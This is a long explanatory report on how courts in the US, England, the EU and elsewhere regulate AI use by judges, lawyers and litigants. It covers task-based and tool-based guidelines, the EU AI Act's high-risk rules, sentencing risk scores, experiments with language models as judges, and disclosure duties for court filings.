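The California row is empty because the standard sets conditions for using AI and leaves judges to decide which tasks meet them. A judge could have a secure tool draft the reasons for a judgment, then check and sign them, and still follow all the guidelines. The general code of judicial ethics would also apply.

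**Transcription and translation** cause the least concern, yet only the Sedona guidelines expressly allow both. The guidelines limit AI to unofficial or preliminary versions, so a party who disputes a word can still go to an official transcript or a qualified interpreter. Some federal appeal courts already use AI for related clerical work. The Ninth Circuit, where people without lawyers brought 49% of appeals last year, uses AI to turn handwritten filings into readable text. The Fifth, Sixth and Ninth Circuits also use it to check filings against procedural and technical requirements, InternetUA reports. If a document fails the check, court staff ask the party to file it again. Judge Jeffrey Sutton of the Sixth Circuit stressed that the AI does not reject the appeal.

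**Summaries** are widely allowed, but courts differ on whether the judge must also read the original documents. English judges must always read them. The New York courts value summaries partly because they give a basic understanding of material that would take an enormous amount of time to review. New York expressly requires a check against the original if other court staff will rely on the summary or if the court will release it to the public. Judges who make summaries for their own use have only the general duty to review AI output thoroughly, which could be read as requiring them to go back to the documents, though New York does not say so explicitly.

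The rule-makers differ most on **legal research**. On a question of settled law, the Sedona guidelines would let a judge use the AI features of a specialist legal database. Pennsylvania would let the same judge use an approved AI tool for preliminary research. In New York, the gap between the list and the advice is unresolved. The federal guidance would call for the most care if the question were new, with good reason, because the judge would have no settled answer to compare with the AI's.

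Drafting the reasons for a decision gets less attention than research, although the reasons show the parties why they won or lost. Dixon and colleagues let AI help draft routine administrative orders and proofread opinions, but do not mention any task between these two. The Pennsylvania board mentions drafting without saying whether it means a letter or a judgment.

Only the Pennsylvania guidance mentions **credibility** by name. Elsewhere, judges would have to infer from a general ban on delegating decisions that AI should not choose between two witnesses. Most judges would see that this rules out asking AI whom to believe, but they might not see the problem with asking it to list the weaknesses in only one witness's account.

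**Facts outside the record**, meaning facts that are not in the evidence and papers before the court, receive the least attention. Suppose a judge hearing a claim about a car accident asks an approved chatbot how long a sedative stays in the blood. The answer may be correct, and the question reveals nothing confidential, but the driver's lawyer will never see the answer and cannot call an expert to challenge it. American codes of judicial conduct generally forbid judges to investigate facts on their own, and the rule-makers may have thought that was enough. A chatbot makes it easier to break that rule by accident, because a judge who asks only for a summary of a medical report may also get an explanation of the medicine.

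### What each kind of rule misses

A list of approved tools is a good way to handle questions about data. The court's technical staff can examine a product and settle the terms with the supplier once, so each judge doesn't have to read a privacy policy. But the list doesn't help a judge work out which tasks an approved tool may be used for. For example, New York's product and data rules would not stop a judge from asking Copilot Chat which of two engineers better explained a bridge collapse. Only the general principle against AI decision-making would count against it, and the judge could reply that they had not yet made the decision.

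Products also change after approval. New York's list describes both Copilot Chat and ChatGPT as using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones surpassed long ago. A supplier can change the model but keep the product's name, and the court's approval would then rest on tests of the earlier model. The New York courts warn users that suppliers regularly add AI to existing products, and ask them to keep checking the list. Judges may not notice such additions. The Santa Barbara Superior Court counts the AI Overview in Google search and the AI Assistant in Adobe Acrobat as generative AI. A judge in Utah who searches Google for a street name may therefore read text written by an AI that isn't on Utah's list, without having chosen to use AI.

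A list of tasks would deal with that search more sensibly, because it could allow a judge to look up a street name for a letter, which is harmless, but not to test a witness's story. But tasks overlap. A judge who asks only for a summary also gets an assessment of the evidence if the AI describes two statements as "broadly consistent". A list of tasks also doesn't distinguish good tools from bad ones unless it includes conditions. Advice against using AI for legal research applies equally to a chatbot that invents cases and to a database that links every proposition to a judgment.

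The lists differ in how they treat uses they don't mention. Pennsylvania judges and staff may use AI only as their policy sets out, so unlisted uses are forbidden. Dixon and colleagues say their guidelines are not exhaustive, so judges who follow them can try a new use if it meets the general principles. Pennsylvania's approach is safer but will annoy judges whose sensible idea is not on the list. Under the guidelines, each judge must recognise when a new use comes too close to deciding the case.

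Someone with technical skill has to vet the products on a list of approved tools, and Rodriguez told Law360 that courts had been "woefully deficient" at this. In California, dozens of superior courts may each examine the same product. Judges can write a list of tasks themselves, and some entries will rarely need updating. The Pennsylvania board's objection to AI judging credibility would still apply if the model changed, because it rests partly on public confidence. New York's advice against general-purpose AI for legal research is based on AI's fabricated citations and faulty analysis, so the court system would have to revisit it as the models improve.

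## When does helping a judge become deciding the case?

Nearly every body that has written AI rules for judges requires a person to make the decision. The English position statement of October 2026, for example, bars AI from determining the outcome of a case. The principle clearly rules out asking a chatbot who should win. It is harder to apply when a judge makes the decision after AI has picked out the documents, written a first draft or scored the defendant's risk of reoffending. Lawmakers in the European Union (EU) have tried to define the limit in legislation.

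### The EU's line

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, and an annex lists high-risk uses. Point 8(a), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces on its website, covers systems intended "to assist a judicial authority in researching and interpreting facts and the law". It also mentions "applying the law to a concrete set of facts". A system can therefore count as high-risk even if it never suggests who should win. The lawmakers were concerned about bias, error, opacity and the right to a fair trial, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 61*.

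Courts may still use high-risk systems, but the systems must meet extra requirements, which apply to court software from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). An amending regulation of May 2026 postponed the requirements, partly because European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards.

According to the European Commission, whose service desk publishes worked examples, software for "purely ancillary administrative activities that do not affect the adjudication of individual cases" falls outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category. A system that helps with facts or law can also fall outside it if it only performs a narrow procedural task, prepares for a human assessment or improves work that a person has finished.

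| Task | High-risk? | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting the reasoning or ruling in a judgment | Yes | Helps the judge interpret facts and apply law |
| Drafting small-claims decisions or undisputed payment orders | Yes | Too close to the decision |
| Finding precedents by analysing the facts of the case | Yes | Part of the core judicial task |
| Searching case law by keyword or general topic | No | Works as a search engine |
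| Building a chronology from the evidence | No | Organises material without evaluating it |
| Transcribing a hearing | No | Technical recording only |
| Polishing the style of a judge's draft | No | Improves finished human work |
| Anonymising a judgment | No | Ancillary administration |

The Commission assesses a product as a whole. Software that only extracts and groups the facts of similar claims could be exempt, but it becomes high-risk if it also finds past decisions and proposes text for the new decision.

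### A summary that leaves out the decisive document

Suppose a builder sues a homeowner for the cost of extra work. A two-line email in the 900-page file shows that the homeowner agreed to the price, but an AI summary leaves the email out. The judge carefully weighs everything in the summary and finds for the homeowner, unaware that the omission decided the case.

The Commission's examples do not give a clear answer. A system that produces a chronology is exempt, but the Commission warns that one that summarises hearing transcripts or selects the key arguments from them might not be. The difference is small, because a chronology also leaves events out.

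In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o as a judge. They had to give it summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent because the trial judgments averaged 164,000 words, which was too long for the model. They warned that a summary might omit nuances critical to a full legal analysis.

A better tool can reduce the risk. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, worked with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County on debt cases in which the defendant had not responded. Their assistant first copies quotes from the file and discards any it cannot find there. It then writes a recommendation from the remaining quotes, with links to the pages. These steps protect mainly against invention. A checklist of seven legal requirements protects against omission, because a missing document leaves a requirement without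 evidence. The judge in the building dispute has no such checklist, because nobody knows in advance which email will matter.

A judge who knows the file can also notice that something is missing. Maritza Dominguez Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, uses AI in "the middle", after the judge's own analysis and before a final check. In *Judges On AI*, Dominguez Braswell (2026) describes using law clerks' memos the same way, reading them only after studying the issues and forming a preliminary view. The English duty to read the underlying documents serves a similar purpose.

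### A draft that the judge barely changes

A judge who asks AI for a draft judgment and edits it lightly is using a high-risk system, according to the Commission's examples. The order of work matters, so software that compares a judge's finished draft with the case file and points out a missed factual question is exempt, as long as it does not suggest the answer. Sir Colin Birss asks Copilot to check his judgments for contradictions, which would probably be exempt as well.

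The amount of editing is a poor test of who decided. A judge may change little in a good draft they agree with, or rewrite every sentence without questioning the conclusion. It matters more whether the judge had a view before reading the draft, but this is hard to prove afterwards. An unedited AI draft might even pass the *VP Evans* test, which requires a decision to show the judge's own independent judgment. Posner has acknowledged that AI opinions can be hard to tell from human ones, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report of his April 2026 lecture.

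Many American judges already sign opinions that their law clerks drafted, which could be an argument for letting AI draft them too. One difference is that a judge can ask a clerk, before signing, why a paragraph is there. A chatbot will also answer that question, but its answer may have little to do with how it produced the paragraph. Dominguez Braswell treats AI much like a clerk in other ways, but does not let it draft opinions, evaluate evidence or recommend outcomes.

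### A risk score at sentencing

Some tools give the judge a score instead of text. COMPAS, a commercial program, estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. A COMPAS report rated Eric Loomis as high-risk, and a Wisconsin judge referred to it when ruling out probation. The judge sentenced him to six years for attempting to flee the police. Loomis appealed, arguing among other things that he could not challenge a method the company kept secret.

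In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis, holding that a judge may consider a COMPAS risk score if the judge observes certain limits. According to the passage that FindLaw reproduces, the score was not "determinative" because the sentencing judge had explained that other, independent factors supported the sentence. *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing*, in Today's General Counsel, lists the warnings that judges must receive with a score: the method is proprietary, nobody has validated it in Wisconsin, and some studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates black offenders as high-risk.

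Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the result but thought the majority had blurred an important distinction. She wrote in her concurring opinion, in Cetient's *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, that a court may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it for the sentence. Law professor Christopher Slobogin doubted that judges could follow the ruling. He pointed out in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* that, other things being equal, a high score makes a minimum sentence much less likely.

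Slobogin's objection is strong, because the test depends on what the judge would have done without the score, and the judge may not know. An appeal court sees only the reasons the judge gave, and a judge can nearly always find other factors to mention.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research on risk scores and judges. In the first randomised field trial, of 1,891 cases, judges who received a score when deciding on pretrial release followed its recommendation 70% of the time. Their rates of wrongly predicting reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges without the score. Other studies also found that judges often override the scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had modest effects at most and that judges do not seem to defer to them blindly. This weakens Slobogin's worry for judges as a group, but a score could still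 have changed the outcome for an individual defendant.

### A question about what a word means

The Eleventh Circuit's *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024) concerned an insurer that had refused to defend a landscaper in a lawsuit over a trampoline he had installed at ground level. One question was whether the work counted as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom spent "hours and hours (and hours)" on it, as quoted in Greenberg Traurig's *11th Circuit Concurrence Makes Modest Proposal*, and then had a clerk ask a chatbot for the word's ordinary meaning. He found the answer sensible and described the exercise in a separate opinion. The court's decision did not depend on the chatbot's answer, because the court rejected the claim without deciding what "landscaping" meant.

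Later that year Newsom asked the models about the phrase "physically restrained" and got varying answers. He argued that the variation reflected everyday speech and might even make the models better guides to ordinary meaning, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Sequel Concurrence on AI Use in Legal Interpretation* (2024). He would still use dictionaries and the other traditional tools of interpretation.

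Research gives some support to both sides. Posner and Saran cite a study in which GPT's answers about which objects count as vehicles matched people's reasonably well. In a later experiment, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), they cite other studies finding that slight changes in wording can change a model's answer markedly, and that training data does not reflect natural, ordinary language. Variation is less worrying if a judge asks many times and reports the spread of answers, as a survey would, because a judge who asks only once cannot tell how typical the answer is. The European Patent Office's boards have refused to accept chatbot answers as evidence of what a patent claim means.

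A trial court convicted Niya Ross of animal cruelty for leaving her dog in a parked car for over an hour on a 98°F (37°C) day. The D.C. Court of Appeals overturned the conviction because the prosecution had not proved how hot the car became or that the dog showed signs of heat distress, according to the Animal Legal & Historical Center's *Ross v. United States*. In *Ross v. United States* (2025), the majority wrote that the prosecution must prove guilt with evidence, "not with appeals to common knowledge".

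Judge Joshua Deahl, dissenting, asked ChatGPT whether, beyond a reasonable doubt, leaving a dog in a car for 80 minutes in that heat would raise "a plain and strong likelihood" of harm. It answered yes. Deahl used the answer to support his argument that a fact-finder could draw on common sense, according to Law360's *District Of Columbia Judges Debate AI In Opinion Nixing Animal Cruelty Conviction* (2025). The majority asked ChatGPT a question from an earlier case, and it answered that a car was probably worth more than $1,000 but that proof beyond a reasonable doubt depended on other factors. Greenberg Traurig's *DC Court of Appeals Weighs In on Use of Large Language Models* describes both exchanges.

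Newsom had asked about a word, much as he might have looked it up in a dictionary. Deahl's question included the facts, the legal test and the standard of proof, so the answer amounted to a verdict. Deahl disclosed the exchange and gave his own reasons, but another judge could ask the same question without disclosing it. Point 8(a) gives little guidance on either judge's use of AI because it applies to systems intended for courts, and both used a general chatbot.

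### Experiments with models as judges

Posner and Saran tested what happens when a model makes the whole decision. They repeated experiments that other researchers had run on American federal judges, using the same cases and changing only a few details. Real cases would have been harder to use, because the judgments might have been in a model's training data and there may be no agreed right answer.

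*Judge AI*, first posted in January 2025, used an appeal against a war crimes conviction. The researchers varied whether the precedent supported the conviction, and whether the defendant had shown remorse and worked for reconciliation or had mocked the tribunal. They ran GPT-4o 100 times, 25 for each combination, and compared it with 31 federal judges and 91 law students. When the precedent supported the conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction all 25 times, while about 40% of the judges did. Across the experiment, the judges leaned towards the sympathetic defendant and gave the precedent little weight. GPT-4o and the students leaned towards the precedent and gave little weight to how sympathetic the defendant was.

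The researchers tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges, but failed. When they told it that real judges respond to sympathy and that it should too, it mentioned the defendant's good deeds but dismissed them as irrelevant. When they asked it to predict how 25 judges would vote, it gave 17 or 18 votes for upholding the conviction in every version of the case.

*Silicon Formalism*, accepted for publication in October 2026, used a more ordinary dispute. A passenger was badly hurt in a car accident, and the judge had to choose between the laws of Kansas and Nebraska. Kansas limited damages for pain and suffering to $250,000, a third of what the court had found she was due, and Nebraska had no limit. Half the versions of the case used a fixed rule from Wyoming, which applies the law of the state where the accident happened. The others used a looser standard from South Dakota, which applies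 the law of the state with "the most significant relationship" to the case. The researchers took this to be the state where both parties lived.

Posner and Saran tested GPT-5, then OpenAI's latest model, along with other models. GPT-5 followed the law in all 200 runs, while the 61 federal judges who had taken the original test did so 52% of the time.

| Decision-maker | Decisions that followed the law |
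|---|---|
| GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1, Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

The newest models are far more consistent than judges on these questions, but a consistent model can still be wrong. GPT-4.1 always followed the South Dakota standard and never followed the Wyoming rule, possibly because it favoured the law of the state where the two people lived. A court that relied on it would have made the same mistake in every Wyoming case, whereas judges who err in different directions leave some disagreement for an appeal court to notice. Running one model 200 times measures how stable that model is, not how 200 independent decision-makers would vote.

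The experiments are less informative about discretion, because the researchers fixed the right answer in advance. Only 31% of the judges chose the law with the damages limit, but 46% would have done so if they had all followed the law. The gap was wider under the loose standard than under the fixed rule. The judges seem to have thought the limit unfair to a badly injured woman, and to have avoided it more when they had more discretion. Posner and Saran doubt that this was always a mistake, since the South Dakota standard arguably allows a court to depart from the law of the shared home state. If it does, GPT-5 used none of that discretion, and the 52% figure understates how well the judges did.

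The judges also worked under artificial conditions, with only 50 minutes and no clerks or colleagues to consult, and some may have misread where the passenger lived.

### Why keep the decision human?

*AI Decision-Making and the Courts*, by the Australian researchers Bell, Bennett Moses and colleagues (2026), assesses courtroom AI against values such as accountability, open justice and procedural fairness. The argument for having a human decide draws on similar values.

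Accountability is the most common reason for leaving the final decision to a judge. A judge has a name, answers to a higher court and can face discipline, and the parties know whom to blame. The objection is that the judge may sign without checking properly. Worledge and colleagues found this happening without any AI. They audited 188 default judgments that the Los Angeles court had granted, and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment altogether and another 10% should have been for a smaller amount. Court attorneys had about four minutes to check more than a dozen requirements in each case. The audit drew 92 of its cases from requests for judgment. The court had refused none of these, although six had major defects.

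In a trial where 66 law students checked cases against seven requirements, those who used an AI assistant were 6% more accurate on the average requirement and 26% faster. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students would have avoided. On six of the seven requirements, they did slightly better than the assistant alone. The students had a checklist and ten minutes per case, so reviewers with four minutes per case might rely on the software more.

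Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's evidence that judges often override risk scores also suggests that review need not become a formality. But a judge can compare a score with their own impression of the defendant. It is much harder to disagree with a fluent summary of documents the judge hasn't read. The field trials don't cover this kind of help, although judges already use general AI tools. In a survey of a random sample of US federal judges, 22.4% used AI at least weekly, according to Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026).

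AI drafting could also threaten judicial independence. AI companies build limits into their models, and Posner and Saran suspect that one of these limits pushes the models towards strict rule-following. If many judges adopted a model's drafts, a company could change the results of thousands of cases by updating its product, perhaps without meaning to. Human judges have leanings too. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies of asylum cases in which outcomes varied enormously from judge to judge, even though the cases were assigned at random. Such differences are unfair to the people affected, but they are spread across many judges whom no single company controls, and voters have some say in who appoints them.

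Judges must also give their own reasons. Posner argues that the reasons a model states may not be what led to its decision. His experiment suggests that judges have the same problem, since sympathy seems to have influenced their decisions but none mentioned it. Three of the 31 judges wrote explanations that pointed to the opposite result, perhaps because they were rushed, whereas GPT-4o never did. The requirement still has some value, because a judge who tries to write out the reasons may find that they don't work and change the decision. A judge who only signs a draft skips that test, even if the draft is good.

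The last argument is that a person has a claim to be judged by another person. Posner argued this in his lecture, saying that in a finely balanced case "I want a human to flip the coin", because people can then argue with the result. The argument appeals most where the law leaves a choice, such as how much mercy to show when sentencing someone. It is weaker for checking whether a debt is too old to collect, where the debtor probably cares more about getting the right answer.

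Parties can also agree to give up a human judge, and Posner pointed to an AI arbitration platform from the American Arbitration Association as an example. But only 6% of debt defendants in Los Angeles respond to the claim at all, so a court that automated decisions in these cases would usually be doing so without the defendant's agreement.

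## What may lawyers and litigants use AI for, and must they say so?

Most courts with rules on AI let lawyers and litigants use it for legal research and to prepare claims, defences and written arguments, as long as a person checks the result. They disagree about whether the filer must also tell the court. Courts are stricter about witness statements and expert reports, because those are evidence.

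Some lawyers already leave much of the drafting to AI. Garfield Law, an English firm, uses it to produce simple court documents, including particulars of claim, which set out what the claimant wants and why. According to the Civil Justice Council, the Solicitors Regulation Authority made the firm name solicitors who remain accountable for its work, and a human lawyer oversees every document. Anyone can also ask a chatbot to draft the same kind of document without involving a solicitor.

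### Four types of American rule

The United States has many of these rules because individual judges can write their own. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025), the federal court for the Northern District of Texas issued the first standing order on AI in filings in 2023, and "hundreds" of state and federal judges had issued or amended orders, local rules or other guidance by November 2025. That count includes all kinds of guidance, so fewer judges require disclosure.

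The Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence and the Courts, which drafted New York's AI policy for judges, also described four types of rule for court papers in its *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025). It found that complete bans on AI in court papers are "rare". New York's rules define AI as a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions", which arguably covers the predictive text on a phone. Developers keep adding such features to everyday software, so a lawyer could break a literal ban without noticing.

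Disclosure duties are more common. Under a Texas rule, an AI-assisted brief "must disclose this fact on the first page", but the party has to identify the parts that AI produced only if the judge orders it.

Some judges also want a certificate. Judge Arteaga wants one for "each and every citation to the law or the record". Judge John Cronan, of the federal court for the Southern District of New York, requires a signed certificate from every lawyer named in the signature block of an AI-assisted filing, Greenberg Traurig reports. A senior partner who signs a motion that a junior lawyer drafted with a chatbot must therefore provide one too.

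Judge Vernon Broderick, of the same court, has required both disclosure and a certificate since 29 October 2025. Five weeks later, in a case against New York's tax department, he told the parties to declare which of their documents, if any, they had prepared with generative AI. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, which tracks such orders, he did this because the rule was so new.

Broderick's rules don't require a certificate when a party uses generative AI for research. This exception is odd because a chatbot asked for supporting cases may well invent some. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure still requires lawyers to check their citations.

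The fourth type of rule reminds filers of AI's risks and their existing duties. Under New York's model rule, for example, anyone who uses an AI tool is "expected to understand that tool's capabilities and limitations". Florida adopted its own AI rule in May 2026 (Black, 2026, *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule*). The next month, Connecticut's judges took a stricter approach, requiring lawyers and people representing themselves to verify all citations and legal authorities that generative AI produces or risk sanctions that could end the case (Law360, *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*).

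### New York: check, but no need to disclose

New York's rule, Part 161, took effect on 1 June 2026 and covers civil and criminal cases in all the state's courts (New York State Unified Court System, *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts*, 2026). Its policy is that courts should not prohibit filers from using AI to prepare papers or require them to disclose that use, because filers' duties "already apply to all submissions, regardless of whether AI tools were used".

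Those duties come from an older rule on signatures. By signing a paper, a lawyer or party certifies that it contains no false statement of material fact and no frivolous legal argument. The Advisory Committee called these duties "manifestly applicable" to papers prepared with generative AI, according to Mondaq's *The More Things Change, the More They Stay the Same*. Under the model rule, the filer also certifies by signing that they have reviewed the paper and that it contains no invented cases or statutes, and nobody has to fill in a separate form.

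The committee first asked whether any AI rule was necessary. Many judges wanted guidance, since courts were still receiving papers with invented citations. The committee opposed a separate rule for the Commercial Division, which hears business disputes, mainly because it preferred one approach for the whole court system.

New York's Part 161 does not make the rules on AI fully uniform, because each judge may adopt the model rule, write a different one or add nothing, according to the New York Unified Court System's *The New York State Unified Court System Has Adopted a New Rule* (2026). Mondaq's *New York's Part 161* advises lawyers to find out at the start of each case whether the court has adopted the model rule. It is unclear whether a judge could still insist on disclosure of AI use, since the policy is against it but judges keep their discretion.

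New York Assembly bill A.8546 would instead require a separate affidavit with every paper drafted with the help of generative AI. The affidavit would disclose the use and certify that "a human being has reviewed the source material". The New York State Bar Association's *Is This AI Rule Necessary?* treats the bill's definition of generative AI as the central issue. If the definition is broad, a lawyer who accepts one rewritten sentence from a word processor might have to swear an affidavit about it.

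On 26 October 2026 the Advisory Committee published a guide for lawyers on the risks of preparing court papers with AI. According to 何's Taiwanese news report *紐約州法院祭AI指引 律師提交文件須防「幻覺」* (2026), the guide advises lawyers to check everything AI produces against authoritative databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis, look for hidden bias and inappropriate wording, and keep a written record of their checks. Lawyers do not have to disclose AI use, according to The Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026).

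A written record of the lawyer's checks is a sensible alternative to disclosure. It stays in the lawyer's file, so the judge doesn't have to read a notice on every brief, but a lawyer whose citation turns out to be false can show what they did to check it. A lawyer with no record will find it harder to claim an honest mistake. Checks for bias are harder to document, because a lawyer can't look bias up in a database as they can a citation.

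### England: a name on the document

In February 2026 a Civil Justice Council working group reached a similar position in a different way. It proposed that statements of case, skeleton arguments and other advocacy documents carry the name of a responsible lawyer instead of a declaration. A skeleton argument is an advocate's written outline of a party's case, given to the judge before a hearing. The proposal also covers chronologies and lists of issues, even when both sides have agreed them.

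The group started from the duties that barristers and solicitors already owe. They must not mislead the court, with an invented case or otherwise, or put forward points that are not properly arguable. Unlike a skeleton argument, a statement of case carries a statement of truth, but the group did not think the two needed different AI rules. It thought the important thing for both was that the court knew who was responsible.

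A declaration would also have to specify which uses of AI count, and the group could not agree on whether research software should. AI is becoming so common in legal tools that lawyers may soon struggle to tell when and how they have used it. The group feared that a declaration that did more than acknowledge responsibility would raise more questions for the court and add to delays.

It was wary of making lawyers name the tool as well. Naming it might be more transparent, but could suggest that some of the responsibility had shifted from the lawyer to the software.

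The Council kept this position in its final report of October 2026 and also rejected a general duty to identify AI tools, according to the Local Government Lawyer. It wants the legal regulators to consider joint guidance and training on AI. The Civil Procedure Rule Committee would then write a practice direction that brings together the courts' existing approach to accuracy, verification and responsibility and explains the current sanctions for misuse, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026). For written arguments, the practice direction would mostly collect existing duties, much as New York's model rule does.

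Sir Colin Birss, who chaired the working group, supports leaving the matter to lawyers' professional duties. In a speech to legal regulators, he said, "You can indeed use AI even though you don't trust it." This approach relies heavily on lawyers remembering not to trust AI. If a skeleton argument cites an invented case, the lawyer named on it is responsible, but the judge still has to spot the error. The judiciary's guidance partly addresses this problem by letting judges ask individual lawyers to confirm that they have independently checked research or citations from a chatbot.

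### Declarations in Canada and the Caribbean

The Federal Court of Canada and courts in Manitoba and Yukon require disclosure of AI use, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *International guidelines for court users, judicial officers and court staff*. Courts in Alberta, Newfoundland and Labrador, Nova Scotia and Quebec do not, but they strongly encourage caution with legal authorities or analysis from AI. A Canadian lawyer may therefore have to declare AI use in a federal case but not in some provincial cases.

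Trinidad and Tobago requires court users to disclose when they have used AI to prepare a document. Chief Justice Ronnie Boodoosingh introduced the rule in a practice direction issued on 7 July 2026, which took effect the next day. The direction allows AI for limited drafting, research and administrative tasks, according to the Trinidad Guardian's *CJ lays out AI rules for Judiciary* (2026). Court users must independently verify all facts and legal authorities. AI may not replace legal judgment, so a lawyer could ask it to draft a section of an argument but should not let it decide which arguments to run.

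Under the Caribbean Court of Justice's February 2025 practice direction, court users need not disclose AI use in every case, but they should do so if the court asks, and explain how they confirmed that the output was accurate. Singapore and New Zealand also leave it to the court to ask.

| When must a filer disclose AI use in written arguments? | Where |
|---|---|
| In every AI-assisted filing | Northern District of Texas; Judge Arteaga; Federal Court of Canada; Manitoba's Court of King's Bench; Supreme Court of Yukon; Trinidad and Tobago |
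| When the court asks | Singapore; New Zealand; Caribbean Court of Justice; England and Wales |
| No general duty | New York and Illinois state courts; Alberta; Newfoundland and Labrador; Nova Scotia; Quebec |

The Supreme Court of New South Wales is hard to classify in the table. An author who has used AI to prepare written submissions must verify in the text that every citation exists, is accurate and is relevant to the case. Only AI users have to do this, so the verification also reveals that they used AI.

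### Does disclosure help the judge?

The best argument for disclosure is that it helps the judge decide what to check. Suppose a judge receives a brief with forty citations the day before a hearing and has time to look up ten. If the lawyer discloses that AI wrote pages six to eight, the judge and the other side can start with those pages. Having to write the notice may also prompt the lawyer to go back and check them.

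Notices of AI use come mostly from careful lawyers, since a lawyer who knows the court's AI rule and follows it has probably checked the citations as well. A lawyer who pastes in a chatbot's answer without reading the cases is less likely to have read the rule, and has good reason not to disclose the AI use. A brief with no notice could therefore be riskier than one with a notice, and a judge who relied on notices to decide which briefs to check would check the wrong ones.

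Judges will also learn less from notices as AI spreads. For one brief, a lawyer might use an AI feature in a legal database, accept a suggested rewrite in a word processor and ask a chatbot to criticize the argument. If all of this counts, nearly every brief will soon carry a notice. If lawyers decide what counts, two briefs prepared in the same way may carry different notices. Judge Arteaga avoids part of this problem with an order asking for the exact passages that contain AI-generated content, but a lawyer who has rewritten an AI draft several times may no longer know which passages those are.

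Opponents of disclosure argue that the duty to verify already deals with the harm, since an invented case misleads the court just as much if a trainee made it up. But lawyers had that duty before chatbots existed, and the Advisory Committee found at the end of 2025 that reports of AI inventions in court papers "remain surprisingly persistent". Supporters of disclosure can fairly say that the duty isn't enough, but disclosure requirements have been in use since 2023 and haven't stopped the false citations either.

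Comparing how often false citations turn up in courts with and without a disclosure duty could show whether the duty reduces them. Neither the Civil Justice Council's interim report nor New York's administrative order includes such a comparison. American courts would suit one well, because judges in the same courthouse have different rules and see many of the same lawyers. The comparison would need care, because judges who write AI rules may also look harder for invented cases and so find more.

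On the arguments alone, the case for a general duty to disclose AI use is weak for lawyers, and a duty to vouch for every citation looks better. With that duty, the filer would not have to work out what counts as AI, and a careless filer could not avoid the duty by keeping quiet. New York's signature rule comes close to this, but lawyers sign papers every day and may stop thinking about what the signature means. Requiring a copy of each case, or a link to it, would be harder to do without thinking, because the lawyer would have to find the case first.

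### Litigants in person

These arguments rely on the filer having professional duties and knowing how to check a citation. Litigants in person have no such duties, and many do not know that a chatbot can invent a case. The Civil Justice Council's working group pointed out that even the most scrupulous of them can get the law wrong when they don't use AI.

American courts often apply the same AI rules to everyone. Judge Arteaga's order covers people who represent themselves, and New York's model rule covers "every attorney or party". This is simple and treats both sides alike, but people without lawyers will find the rules much harder to follow. New York's guide tells lawyers to check AI output in Westlaw or LexisNexis, both expensive subscription services. Many judgments are free online, so people without lawyers can at least find out whether a case exists, but they asked the chatbot because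 they lack the legal skill to work out whether the case supports their argument.

New Zealand's courts have separate AI guidelines for lawyers and non-lawyers. England has nothing comparable yet, though judges there can ask about chatbot use and remind litigants that they are responsible for what they put before the court.

The case for requiring a declaration of AI use is stronger for litigants than for lawyers. The working group thought a declaration might at least alert the court that the material could be inaccurate or fictitious. A litigant who doesn't know that chatbots invent cases has no reason to hide having used one, so the people whose papers need checking are more likely to declare it. But litigants might ignore the requirement, and the group was wary of discouraging them from using AI, so it reached no view.

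Judges' experience of these papers is mixed. Birss told the regulators that "a real lawyer will be far better than these chatbots", but that many of the people using them would never see a real lawyer. According to *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case* (Rose, 2026), these people often explained their cases more clearly and made more relevant points than they would have alone, but one litigant had recently filed a 300-page skeleton argument. Birss also raised the possibility that AI could mask a litigant's lack of mental capacity, since someone who cannot follow the proceedings may still file a fluent document.

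Clearer court papers do not always help to resolve a dispute. Litigants' use of AI tools in the family courts could undermine efforts "to de-escalate conflict", according to a report described in *Family law AI tools “could make conflict worse”* (Hilborne, 2026). A parent who asks a chatbot for the strongest case against the other parent may get one, but the two may have to share the care of a child for years.

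Nobody yet knows whether AI leaves litigants in person better off overall. The Nuffield Foundation's *Artificial intelligence & justice* (2026) found that AI was spreading through the justice system in England and Wales much faster than independent evidence about its effects, and that no pilot or testing process covers litigants' informal use of it. A review described in Jones's *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* (2026) found that the justice system measures AI's performance by efficiency, not by whether it helps people with their legal problems.

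Birss has proposed the simpler measure of limiting litigants in person to perhaps five pages for setting out their case, with as many exhibits as they want. The Supreme Court, the Court of Appeal and some business courts already have page limits, and Birss saw no good reason for the lower courts to have none. "I propose to do it," he said, a month before becoming Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales.

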